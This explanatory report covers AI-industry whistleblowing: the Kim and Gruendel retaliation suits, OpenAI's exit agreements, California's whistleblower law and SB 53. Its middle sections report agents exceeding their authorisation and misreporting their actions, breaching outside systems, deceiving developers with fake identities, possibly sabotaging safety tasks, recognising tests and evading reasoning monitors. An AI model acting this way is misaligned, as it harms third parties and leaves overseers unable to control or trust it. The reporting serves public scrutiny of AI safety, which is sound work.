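Publicity explains less of what happened at OpenAI. Adler's essay and the reports about Beiermeister may have made the launch more embarrassing, but the feature had already missed its first release date when the Journal reported her dismissal. Investors as well as employees were worried. OpenAI was also having trouble training models to produce erotic content after teaching earlier ones to avoid it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. The week it dropped the feature, OpenAI also closed its video app Sora, and a planned $1 billion investment from Disney collapsed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI was trying to concentrate on its main products, so it had good commercial reasons to drop a feature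 that was late and unpopular with its own advisers.

The staff objections probably still had some influence. OpenAI said it was waiting because it needed to better understand emotional attachment and explicit chats, which closely matches what employees and advisers had been saying. They could also point to the age-check results, which showed that the system let in too many children. Even an executive who saw nothing wrong with sexual content for adults could accept that argument.

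Staff at both companies objected early. Sinha and Davis wrote their emails in the month or so around the release of Meta's companions, when changing them would have been relatively easy. But outsiders did not know what Meta's rules permitted or that its head of child safety policy considered part of the product indefensible. Altman announced adult mode two months before its planned launch, so former employees, advisers and investors had time to object before anyone used it, and could do so without leaking anything.

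## What happens when an employee who objected is dismissed and sues?

Ryan Beiermeister disputes OpenAI's reason for dismissing her, but outsiders cannot judge who is right because the relevant messages are private. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over such records. Two people who worked on safety at other companies lost their jobs in September 2025, and both have sued, claiming that their employers dismissed them for warning about the companies' products. Robert Gruendel sued the robot maker Figure AI that November, and Devin Kim sued Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and its owner, SpaceX, in June 2026.

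### What each side has to prove

An employee suing for retaliation in California has to show that they reported something they reasonably believed was illegal, that the employer punished them, and that the report contributed to the punishment. The report can be internal. Neither Kim nor Gruendel is known to have gone to a regulator or the press before losing his job, so each man's lawsuit was his first known external disclosure.

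The employee must have reasonably believed that the product was dangerous or that the company broke the law, but does not have to prove that either was true. A jury could therefore find for or against Kim without deciding whether xAI's chatbot, Grok, discriminates against anyone.

The motive is usually the hardest part to prove, since few managers write down that they are dismissing someone for complaining. Employees rely on indirect evidence, such as recent praise or an employer's explanation that keeps changing. Timing matters too. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), by the law firm DDG, explains that one Californian statute presumes retaliation if the dismissal comes within 90 days of a protected complaint, though the employer can rebut this. Gruendel and Kim both invoke that statute and say they had raised concerns only days before they were dismissed.

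The company can argue that the employee never reported anything illegal and merely disagreed with a business decision. It can also argue that it would have dismissed the employee even without the warning. Under California's main whistleblower law, once the employee has shown that the warning contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove this second defence with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the employee had to meet.

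A suit begins with a complaint, in which the employee's lawyers set out the allegations. They need a reasonable basis for these, but they choose which facts to include, and nobody has yet cross-examined a witness. If the company asks the judge to dismiss the case at this stage, the judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the conduct described would be illegal. A refusal to dismiss the case therefore doesn't show that the allegations are accurate. Each side can test the other's account later, when both must produce documents and their witnesses answer questions under oath. Many cases settle before trial, and some employment contracts send disputes to private arbitration, where the public may learn very little.

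### Devin Kim and Grok

Kim's account comes mainly from *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his law firm, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed in Santa Clara County on 9 June. He joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and built software that staff used to collect training data and evaluate models. In December 2024 xAI promoted him to lead its research tools, and he began reporting to Jimmy Ba, a co-founder. He moved to the safety team full-time in July 2025.

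Kim's first complaint in the filing dates from December 2024, after xAI released an image generator for Grok. He told Ba and Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, that safety work had too few resources. The next month he warned that Grok might give usable instructions for making bombs or biological weapons. In July 2025 he proposed to Keiran Paster, who led a research team, that xAI improve its tests for biological risks and train the model to refuse dangerous questions. Kim alleges that Ba responded to such concerns with "AI safety is useless" and had earlier said that "AI will kill us all anyway".

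The other main warning was about discrimination. In June 2025, Kim and Hendrycks began to study Grok's political bias and its treatment of different racial groups. Kim says he told Ba that the model was biased, and that Ba resisted guardrails for the coming release of Grok 4. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The next day, Musk announced the release of Grok 4.

xAI blamed the posts on bad code. Kim's lawyers blame clumsy instructions that xAI had added to counter a perceived bias instead of correcting the training. On that account, Kim had warned about the underlying fault, and the posts came from a bad attempt to fix it. That supports his argument for better testing, but he had not predicted this particular failure.

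The lawyers also call his concerns "remarkably prescient" because Grok produced sexual deepfakes, including some of minors, after he left. This is a weaker match because the specific warnings in the complaint concern weapons and discrimination. The closest thing to a warning about images is his general complaint about resources in December 2024.

Kim's most serious allegation about a launch is that Ba misrepresented aspects of Grok Code 1, a programming model, during its August 2025 release to avoid safety testing that European Union rules required. Supposedly, Ba indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly, and Musk had to intervene. If this is true, an executive used deception to try to avoid legally required testing, which is much worse than giving testers too little time.

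But Kim's lawyers do not identify the rule or say what Ba misrepresented, whom he misled or how Kim knew. They also do not list the episode among the things Kim complained about, so in this case it serves mainly as evidence of Ba's attitude. A European regulator would have more reason than a Californian jury to find out what happened.

### Three days in September

In August 2025 Kim wrote a report on discrimination in the model and sent it to xAI's legal department, with a copy to Ba. Kim presented the findings to the head of legal, Lily Lim, and later to Musk. On Friday 12 September he gave Musk an update. According to Kim, Musk questioned whether Ba understood how xAI evaluated its models and said Ba had been unable to name a single rubric the company used.

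On Monday evening Ba took Kim to an interview room and told him that the safety project was "not working out". Kim phoned Hendrycks, who said the dismissal had no basis. Ba had Kim end the call and told him he was fired, and a human resources representative escorted him out. Kim and Hendrycks had planned to demonstrate their work around that time, and Kim was due to present it to the company's leadership that week. Hendrycks later told Kim that Ba had kept changing the reason for the dismissal.

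The sequence makes retaliation plausible, but there are other explanations. Ba may have honestly thought the project was failing, or he may have resented being shown up in front of Musk. Kim's lawyers also claim that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his equity from vesting. A complaint may allege several motives, and the warnings need only have contributed to the dismissal, but a dismissal purely to save on equity would not be retaliation for whistleblowing.

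Hendrycks would be an important witness because he heard part of the meeting and argued with Ba afterwards. He is also close to Kim, who is now president of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks co-founded. Mullick (2026) reports the appointment in *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* and adds that Kim sued as SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position may be keen to settle. xAI's lawyers could ask about Kim's new post and the timing of the suit, though neither makes Kim's account false.

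Kim does not blame Musk for the dismissal. His lawyers write that Musk expected xAI to follow the law and test its models properly, and that Ba ignored those directives. This helps Kim because it presents him as defending company policy against a manager who was breaking it. It may also be tactical to blame Ba, whom Mullick calls a former co-founder, rather than Musk, who could approve a settlement.

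The lawyers quote no directive from Musk, and parts of their account do not fit well with the claim. They trace the instructions behind the Hitler posts to Musk's wish for models that rejected anything he considered "woke". And when Kim wrote to Musk on the night of his dismissal to ask for his job back so he could continue the safety work, Musk did not reply.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and no court had yet tested the claims, according to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026), published two days after the filing. xAI's likeliest legal argument is that Kim was predicting harm rather than reporting a crime. His lawyers cite a federal law on weapons information, for example, but their theory depends on xAI knowing, or having reason to know, that particular users planned violence. Kim needs only to show that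 his belief was reasonable, which is easier, though a jury may wonder whether an engineer worried about anthrax was really thinking about a breach of the law.

### Robert Gruendel and the robots

Gruendel's warnings are easier to connect to existing law because he was partly trying to protect Figure's employees. Figure develops humanoid robots for workplaces and, eventually, homes, and Gruendel became its principal robotic safety engineer in October 2024. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes his claim that he found "no formal safety procedures, incident-reporting systems, or risk-assessment processes" in his first week.

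Chief executive Brett Adcock and chief engineer Kyle Edelberg at first approved a safety plan. In early 2025 Adcock asked what it would take to put the robots in homes, and Gruendel drew up another plan. He says Adcock missed the meeting about it and did not respond to a shorter version.

In July 2025 Gruendel measured how hard the company's Figure 02 robot could hit. He reported that it moved at "super-human speed" and generated 20 times the force at which a person feels pain. He calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. He wrote to Adcock that the robot could cause severe permanent injury, received no answer, and then told Edelberg that staff needed to keep their distance from the robots. He also described a malfunctioning robot that punched a steel refrigerator door next to an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep gash.

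These measurements are the easiest claims to check in either lawsuit, because Figure should have the test data and an independent engineer could repeat the test. But the results concern what one model could do in a test, and Figure might answer that it would limit the force before selling a robot to families. That answer would be less relevant to the safety of employees who were already working beside the machines. Gruendel says the company first cooperated with his effort to add an emergency stop button, then largely abandoned the effort. He also says it removed another safety feature because someone disliked how it looked.

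Gruendel also says Figure showed investors a detailed safety plan, which they liked. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post on the case, reports Gruendel's claim that Edelberg substantially downgraded the plan after the funding round closed. Gruendel warned the leadership that this "could be interpreted as fraudulent". A company may change its plans after raising money, so a court would need to know whether Figure's leaders meant to follow this one when they presented it. Dated versions of the plan and related messages could show that.

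Figure told the broadcaster CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel "for poor performance" and that his claims were "falsehoods" it would "thoroughly discredit in court". Poor performance is hard to reconcile with Gruendel's account that a vice president raised his salary by $10,000 a year on 29 July and praised his "continued growth and impact". The same vice president dismissed him on 2 September. Gruendel says the official reason then was a "change in business direction". If Figure's records confirm this, the company has given two different explanations, and juries tend to distrust an employer that changes its reason for a dismissal.

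Figure can also cite a LinkedIn post of 30 June in which Gruendel wrote that the company's "safety-forward approach" consistently put the highest risks first. The post was about the robot's battery, and safety staff are often expected to promote their employer's work, so it does not contradict his later findings about force. It is harder to reconcile with his description of a company that had neglected safety since his first week.

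### Too late for the launch

| | Kim v. xAI and SpaceX | Gruendel v. Figure AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the product | Grok was already public, and xAI kept releasing new models | Figure was preparing its robots for homes |
| Dismissal | 15 September 2025, three days after he briefed Musk | 2 September 2025, days after written warnings |
| Reason he says he heard | The safety project was "not working out" | A "change in business direction" |
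| Lawsuit | 9 June 2026, almost nine months later | 21 November 2025, less than 12 weeks later |
| First public response | None immediately | He performed poorly, and his claims are false |

Kim's suit came too late to affect Grok 4 or Grok Code 1, which xAI had released the previous summer. When Kim sued, the deepfakes had also already led to lawsuits and official investigations. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) dates Gruendel's complaint to 21 November, early enough for customers and regulators to ask Figure about the force measurements before the robots became common in homes.

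Both men want compensation and punitive damages, and Kim also wants a declaration that xAI acted unlawfully, but neither is asking a court to change or withdraw a product. If the suits make the products safer, it will probably be because of the records they bring out, as with the Meta emails that New Mexico obtained. The most useful records would be Kim's August report, xAI's communications about European testing, and Figure's impact data. xAI may resist handing over exchanges with its lawyers, which could include some of Kim's discussions with the legal department, and either company can ask a judge to keep trade secrets sealed. A settlement might also end the suits before any of these records become public.

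### The manager who wanted to ship

Both men say they took their concerns to someone who was also trying to release the product. Ba supervised Kim and, by Kim's account, wanted xAI to reach superintelligence before anyone else. Adcock wanted robots in homes, and Gruendel had to persuade him to accept the safety work this required. One Figure vice president allegedly said the company could not follow Gruendel's safety requirements because the chief executive "would shoot us if we did it".

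Some overlap is unavoidable, since the person who runs a product, often a founder in a young company, needs to hear about its faults and has the authority to fix them. The greater danger is that the same person can also dismiss the objector.

Kim took his concerns past his manager to the safety adviser, the head of legal and finally Musk, which is more access than most employees get. But Hendrycks could only argue with Ba, and Kim doesn't mention anyone reviewing the dismissal before it took effect. If xAI had required someone outside Ba's team to approve the dismissal of an employee with an open safety complaint, Kim might still have been dismissed. The review would probably have taken a few days, though, and Kim was due to present his findings that week, so he might have been able to present them first.

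## Has an objection inside a developer stopped a launch?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, because of poor results in internal safety tests. This is the clearest public example of a developer cancelling a launch over something its own staff found. ChatGPT's adult mode is a weaker example, since OpenAI also had commercial reasons to drop it. There may be others, because the public rarely hears about products that companies abandon.

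It is less clear that anyone at OpenAI had to object, because the public accounts describe test results and a decision but don't name an employee who argued for cancelling or an executive who argued against it. The case is good evidence that a safety finding can stop a launch, but weaker evidence of what happens when staff and leadership disagree.

### What the tests found

OpenAI had been releasing models quickly, and it expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help, as Gangwar reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). A model used this way, called an agent, receives a goal, operates software to reach it and reports back.

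Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One covered whether the model stayed within its authorisation, and the other covered how it reported its actions.

The two faults are more dangerous together. Suppose an agent is repairing a program and needs a password it does not have. If it tends to exceed its task, it may search other people's files for one. If it then leaves the search out of its report, the user won't know that anything went wrong.

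Jain also described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and "avoiding laziness", Kobie reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (2026). OpenAI wanted both, because a model that gives up at every obstacle is of little use. Deciding how to balance the two takes judgment, even when the tests produce exact scores.

OpenAI had recent reasons to worry about both faults. Over the summer, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models. Kobie adds that by late September OpenAI had also admitted that its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and several US government websites, and had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

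*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal broke the news of the cancellation and OpenAI confirmed it later that day. It is unclear whether the Journal learned of it from a leak, a company briefing or both. Jain was ready to explain the results within hours, which suggests that OpenAI had at least prepared an answer. The company was also holding its developer conference the next day, where people would probably have asked about the model. Even if an employee leaked the news, OpenAI had already made the decision. Meta, by contrast, changed its chatbot rules only after Reuters asked about them.

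### Why this finding may have succeeded

Several things set the case apart from earlier ones, but only some of them are documented.

| Possible reason | What is on record | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable standard | The model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations | OpenAI had set a passing score in advance |
| A finding from the team responsible for the tests | The head of safety systems explained the decision | Her staff ran the tests and recommended cancelling |
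| Senior backing | OpenAI confirmed the decision, and Altman has supported a slower pace for the industry | Altman personally approved this cancellation |
| Public alarm | OpenAI had admitted a series of breaches by its agents | The breaches made the company stricter |
| A low cost | GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and OpenAI planned to reuse the new model's base | The low cost made the decision easier |

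The measurable standard probably mattered most. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went beyond its target 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards used in public products. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that this model never did. OpenAI has not publicly tied the test to the cancellation, but it could use the test to compare models on the kind of fault Jain described.

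Staff in earlier cases had less evidence. Shane Jones had images but no figure for how often they appeared, the testers of the flattering GPT-4o update had only a sense that something was off, and those testing the original GPT-4o had asked for more time. Executives can refuse a request for more time without contradicting any evidence. To release GPT-6.1 Astra, executives would have had to explain why a model that had become worse on two safety measures was still good enough.

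After the flattering update, OpenAI had also promised to let behaviour problems block a launch. The cancellation seems to follow from that promise, though this is an inference.

A favourable comparison with the previous model offers little reassurance if that model was itself unsafe. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it had created fake identities to deceive developers. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI's perfect score for the same model therefore covered only part of the problem.

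Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher who works on monitoring, also said he was "very worried" that GPT-6 Astra was sabotaging safety-related tasks it disliked, according to the AI newsletter Transformer. OpenAI had written in the system card that it would probably fail to catch a model that was secretly underperforming, and a suspicion that tests cannot confirm is much harder to act on than a bad score. It is not known whether Williams raised his concern before the launch, so his remark does not show that managers overruled him.

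OpenAI may have given up the update because it had little to lose. It had just launched a flagship model and could keep selling it. Some users did promise to switch to Anthropic, and the company lost a product it could have shown at its conference. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Even so, giving up an update is a much smaller loss than giving up the year's main product. OpenAI did not give up GPT-6 Astra itself. After the August pause over the model's cyber capabilities, the company added safeguards and released it on 3 September.

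### Did the next model fix the faults?

OpenAI said it would build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on the failings. On 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for its next releases, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card's main findings point by point, and they suggest a partial repair. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, especially those in which the model worked as an agent. These evaluations measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work.

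That resembles one of the two faults in the cancelled model, which had also become worse at reporting what it did. It may be a milder form, since omitting an obstacle from a report misleads the user but is less alarming than hiding an unauthorised action. The summary compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.1, so outsiders cannot tell from it how much OpenAI improved the model in those seven weeks.

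GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the large developers, argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. OpenAI disclosed these weaknesses and said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. It evidently considered the weaknesses acceptable for release, but a tester who had seen the previous model cancelled might reasonably ask what standard a model now had to meet.

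### A company that can stop alone can also proceed alone

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, an article for Transformer, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should be making it. Developers have strong financial reasons to offer the best model on the market. If one holds back, a competitor can take its customers, and companies that are behind have even more reason to ignore a safety problem. Jackson also doubts that OpenAI has earned much trust, because it repeatedly failed to control its agents and took weeks to tell Australian officials about the breach there.

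Jackson mostly rejects the suspicion that OpenAI cancelled the model to make its technology seem powerful. Many people who work on AI sincerely believe it is dangerous, and investors had been reacting badly to safety news.

The release of GPT-6.2 illustrates the argument. OpenAI decided that one model's results were too poor and that another's, which included a decline in honest reporting, were good enough. Both decisions may have been right, but OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard for passing and stood to profit from the launch. It did not need anyone outside the company to agree that the model was honest enough.

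The US government could have intervened in an OpenAI launch, as it had with Anthropic's models in June. But the June executive order gave no agency the job of checking whether a model reports its own actions truthfully. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

Cancelling a launch also leaves the model inside the company. Based on later tests, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. If so, the danger came from running agents internally without those safeguards, and a launch review would have come too late. Jain acknowledged the wider problem when she said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe both inside the company and in products for users.

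### The resignation of David Robinson

Five days after the cancellation, The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had worked at the company for three and a half years, helping draft the Preparedness Framework and overseeing the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

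Robinson called his colleagues smart and hard-working, but wrote that as OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next", it fails to take enough care. He mainly criticized what the company calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and strengthening the safeguards in response. He argued that this method guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He gave the Hugging Face breach as an example.

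A safety employee who resigned from OpenAI wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his remark that he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. This is one of his more useful criticisms, because OpenAI could hire such people without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

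The analogy is limited because engineers understand how reactors can fail much better than anyone understands a new AI model, and careful planning helps less against faults nobody has thought of. Robinson partly accepts this, since he also calls for a new science of controlling autonomous systems, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

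OpenAI could fairly defend trial and error by citing its scope test, which it designed in response to the Hugging Face breach. Testing for the same kind of fault later helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra. Robinson could answer that OpenAI learned the lesson only after another company's systems were breached. He also said that the industry's measures of whether AI systems match human values are coarse. If he is right, a launch review that relies on those measures will sometimes pass a model it should stop.

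OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He also promised tighter security in research and testing, more work with outside evaluators and better live monitoring. The company had just cancelled a model and halted training of its most advanced ones, so it had examples to support the first part of this reply.

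The reply does not really address Robinson's point about pace. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two smaller models later that month, planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October and released GPT-6.2 in mid-November. Removing one launch gave staff some time, but the next system card was due within weeks. Robinson wrote that he and his colleagues were so busy that they "seldom had the chance to consider big changes", and he gave this as his reason for leaving instead of fighting for reform inside.

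Robinson's claims are harder to check than a test result. Press accounts of the essay don't describe a particular launch he tried to stop or a warning that managers rejected. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak out was his alone. He has unusually direct experience of the launches, though others who worked on them may have found the pace acceptable.

The cancellation is compatible with Robinson's resignation because OpenAI's launch review could stop a model that scored badly without changing how the company developed models. Robinson had worked on a dozen launches and still thought that development was unsafe. He wanted different staffing, more time and a different culture, which no single launch decision could provide. He concluded that companies needed stronger incentives for safety, and that these had to come from outside.

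## What may AI employees disclose, and what protects them?

In October 2026, David Robinson criticised OpenAI in a magazine after leaving the company. Before May 2024, a researcher who did this could have lost shares worth millions of dollars, but OpenAI has since withdrawn the contract terms that made this possible. California and the European Union have adopted laws that protect some warnings about AI, but those laws rarely help an employee who goes straight to a journalist.

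### OpenAI's exit agreements

A confidentiality agreement limits what an employee may reveal. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company, even based on public information. OpenAI asked departing employees to agree to both.

Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, described the OpenAI contract in May 2024 after seeing a copy. The non-disparagement promise lasted for life, and a former employee could break it by admitting that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, according to the passage of Piper's article that Willison reproduces. Vested equity is a stake in the company that an employee has already earned, so OpenAI was threatening to take back past pay. Because the promise was secret, former staff could not explain why they were silent, and outsiders could easily mistake their silence for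 a lack of concerns.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision, in a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, Vox then obtained company documents that contained such terms and bore the signatures of Altman and other senior executives. The signatures show that the terms had passed through the company's leadership, but they do not prove that Altman was lying, because a chief executive may sign papers without reading every clause.

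On 23 May, about a week after the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the non-disparagement clause. This covered Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) adds that the company released most former staff from the clause and removed it from future exit papers. The release excluded employees whom OpenAI had also promised not to criticise. Confidentiality duties remained, so a former tester could now say that a launch had been rushed, but could still face a legal claim for handing over the test results.

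### The request for a "right to warn"

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six did not give their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

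1. The company will not use contracts to prevent criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let current and former staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

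The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would be deciding when to break a duty of confidence. A company also has good reasons to keep some information about risks secret. For example, a description of how to bypass a model's safeguards may help attackers more than the public. The signatories partly allowed for this by accepting that staff should avoid releasing confidential material unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists. But an employee and a company would be likely to disagree about whether a process is adequate, and the signatories did not propose anyone to decide.

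OpenAI had already met much of the first request when it withdrew the exit terms. Its anonymous Integrity Line meets only part of the second, because OpenAI's Compliance team runs it and it does not send reports to an independent expert organisation. OpenAI has not accepted the fourth request, because its policy still treats unauthorised disclosure to the media as misconduct.

### The complaint to the SEC

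The contracts may also have been illegal. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule forbids anyone, including privately held companies, from obstructing people who want to report possible securities law violations to the agency. Using or threatening to use a confidentiality agreement to obstruct them can break the rule.

Anonymous whistleblowers relied on this rule when they complained about OpenAI in June 2024. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) summarises four alleged violations. The non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC, and employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also had to keep the agreements themselves confidential and waive the rewards Congress had created for whistleblowers. The SEC can pay a share of large penalties to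 people whose information leads to them, so waiving these rewards removed a financial reason to come forward.

The whistleblowers' lawyers wanted the SEC to make OpenAI tell all current and past employees that the terms were void, and to fine the company even if it had already corrected the terms. In August, Grassley wrote to Altman to ask how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. The answer would have helped to show whether the consent requirement had ever stopped a report.

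Stephen Kohn, one of the lawyers, said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). The SEC told reporters that it does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024). No penalty against OpenAI over the agreements has become public.

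Kohn advised AI employees that their safest route was an anonymous, confidential complaint to the SEC or the agency that regulates commodity trading. That is good advice for someone who can show that a company misled its investors, as Robert Gruendel claims Figure AI might have done with its safety plan. It is less useful for someone who only thinks a product is dangerous, because neither agency is responsible for deciding whether a chatbot is safe.

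### What company policies promise

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy after the dispute over its exit terms and expanded it in January 2026. The policy forbids retaliation for good-faith reports and covers contractors as well as employees, so on paper it protects more people than California law does. But a contractor who lost work might find it hard to enforce in court because it is only the company's own promise.

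OpenAI's policy counts subtle punishment, such as deliberately isolating someone, as retaliation, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". An employer and an employee can easily disagree about which of these a decision was. Figure, for example, says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. OpenAI's policy also treats removing documents from its computer systems as theft unless the removal is legally protected, so an employee who wants to show a regulator a test report needs to know the law before copying it.

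Other developers have been slower to publish their rules. In July 2025 xAI said in a survey response that its policy was private because it applied only to xAI employees, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI declined to answer, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025). xAI's explanation is weak, because people deciding whether to join the company would want to read the policy, as would legislators deciding whether staff need more protection. The campaign post *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* also names Google DeepMind and Mistral as companies without a public policy at the time.

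Anthropic said in the same survey in November 2025 that its policy was not public, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). But it had named its three main reporting channels on its website and given the institute further details, including protection for external reports. Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that OpenAI's later update followed similar steps by Anthropic. Competition between the two companies may have helped, since neither wants to look more secretive than the other.

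### California's general law

An employee who loses a job cannot rely on company policy alone. Devin Kim and other employees in California can use the state's main whistleblower law against any employer. The law protects a report if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that it reveals a violation of a state or federal law or of a local, state or federal regulation.

Under the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024), a protected report must go to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. The law also protects testimony to a public body that is holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry. It does not list journalists as recipients. The protection applies whether or not reporting problems is part of the employee's job. Without that rule, a company could argue that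 a safety tester who reported a violation was only doing routine work.

A company that retaliates may have to pay the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, plus any damages a court awards. But the law does not stop an employer from acting against someone who discloses trade secrets, which may include unpublished test results or details of a model. A separate federal law gives immunity to a person who passes a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. That immunity does not cover sending the same file to a newspaper.

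The main gap in protection, which the Right to Warn signatories described, is that an employee who reports a dangerous model has no violation to point to if the company released it lawfully. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, adds that the law leaves out contractors, although AI companies often use them for red-teaming and safety evaluations.

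### What SB 53 added

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and partly closes the first gap. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. More companies may qualify, because developers seldom publish how much computing power they use.

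SB 53 creates new legal duties, and any employee can report a company for breaking them. It also lets some safety staff report a danger even if nobody has broken the law.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places most of its new duties on large developers. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. Each must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it launches a new frontier model, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows the framework. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

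An employee who sees a large developer break its own safety framework can now report a violation of state law. In 2024, a breach of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was a broken promise, and an employee who reported it might have had no legal protection. However, each company writes its own framework, and a vague one is harder to break. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

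The protection for reporting a danger is much narrower, covering only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI points out that this could mean anyone who works on information security, or only the few people who study catastrophic risks, and a court may eventually have to decide.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. In that incident the model must also do one of the following:

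- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

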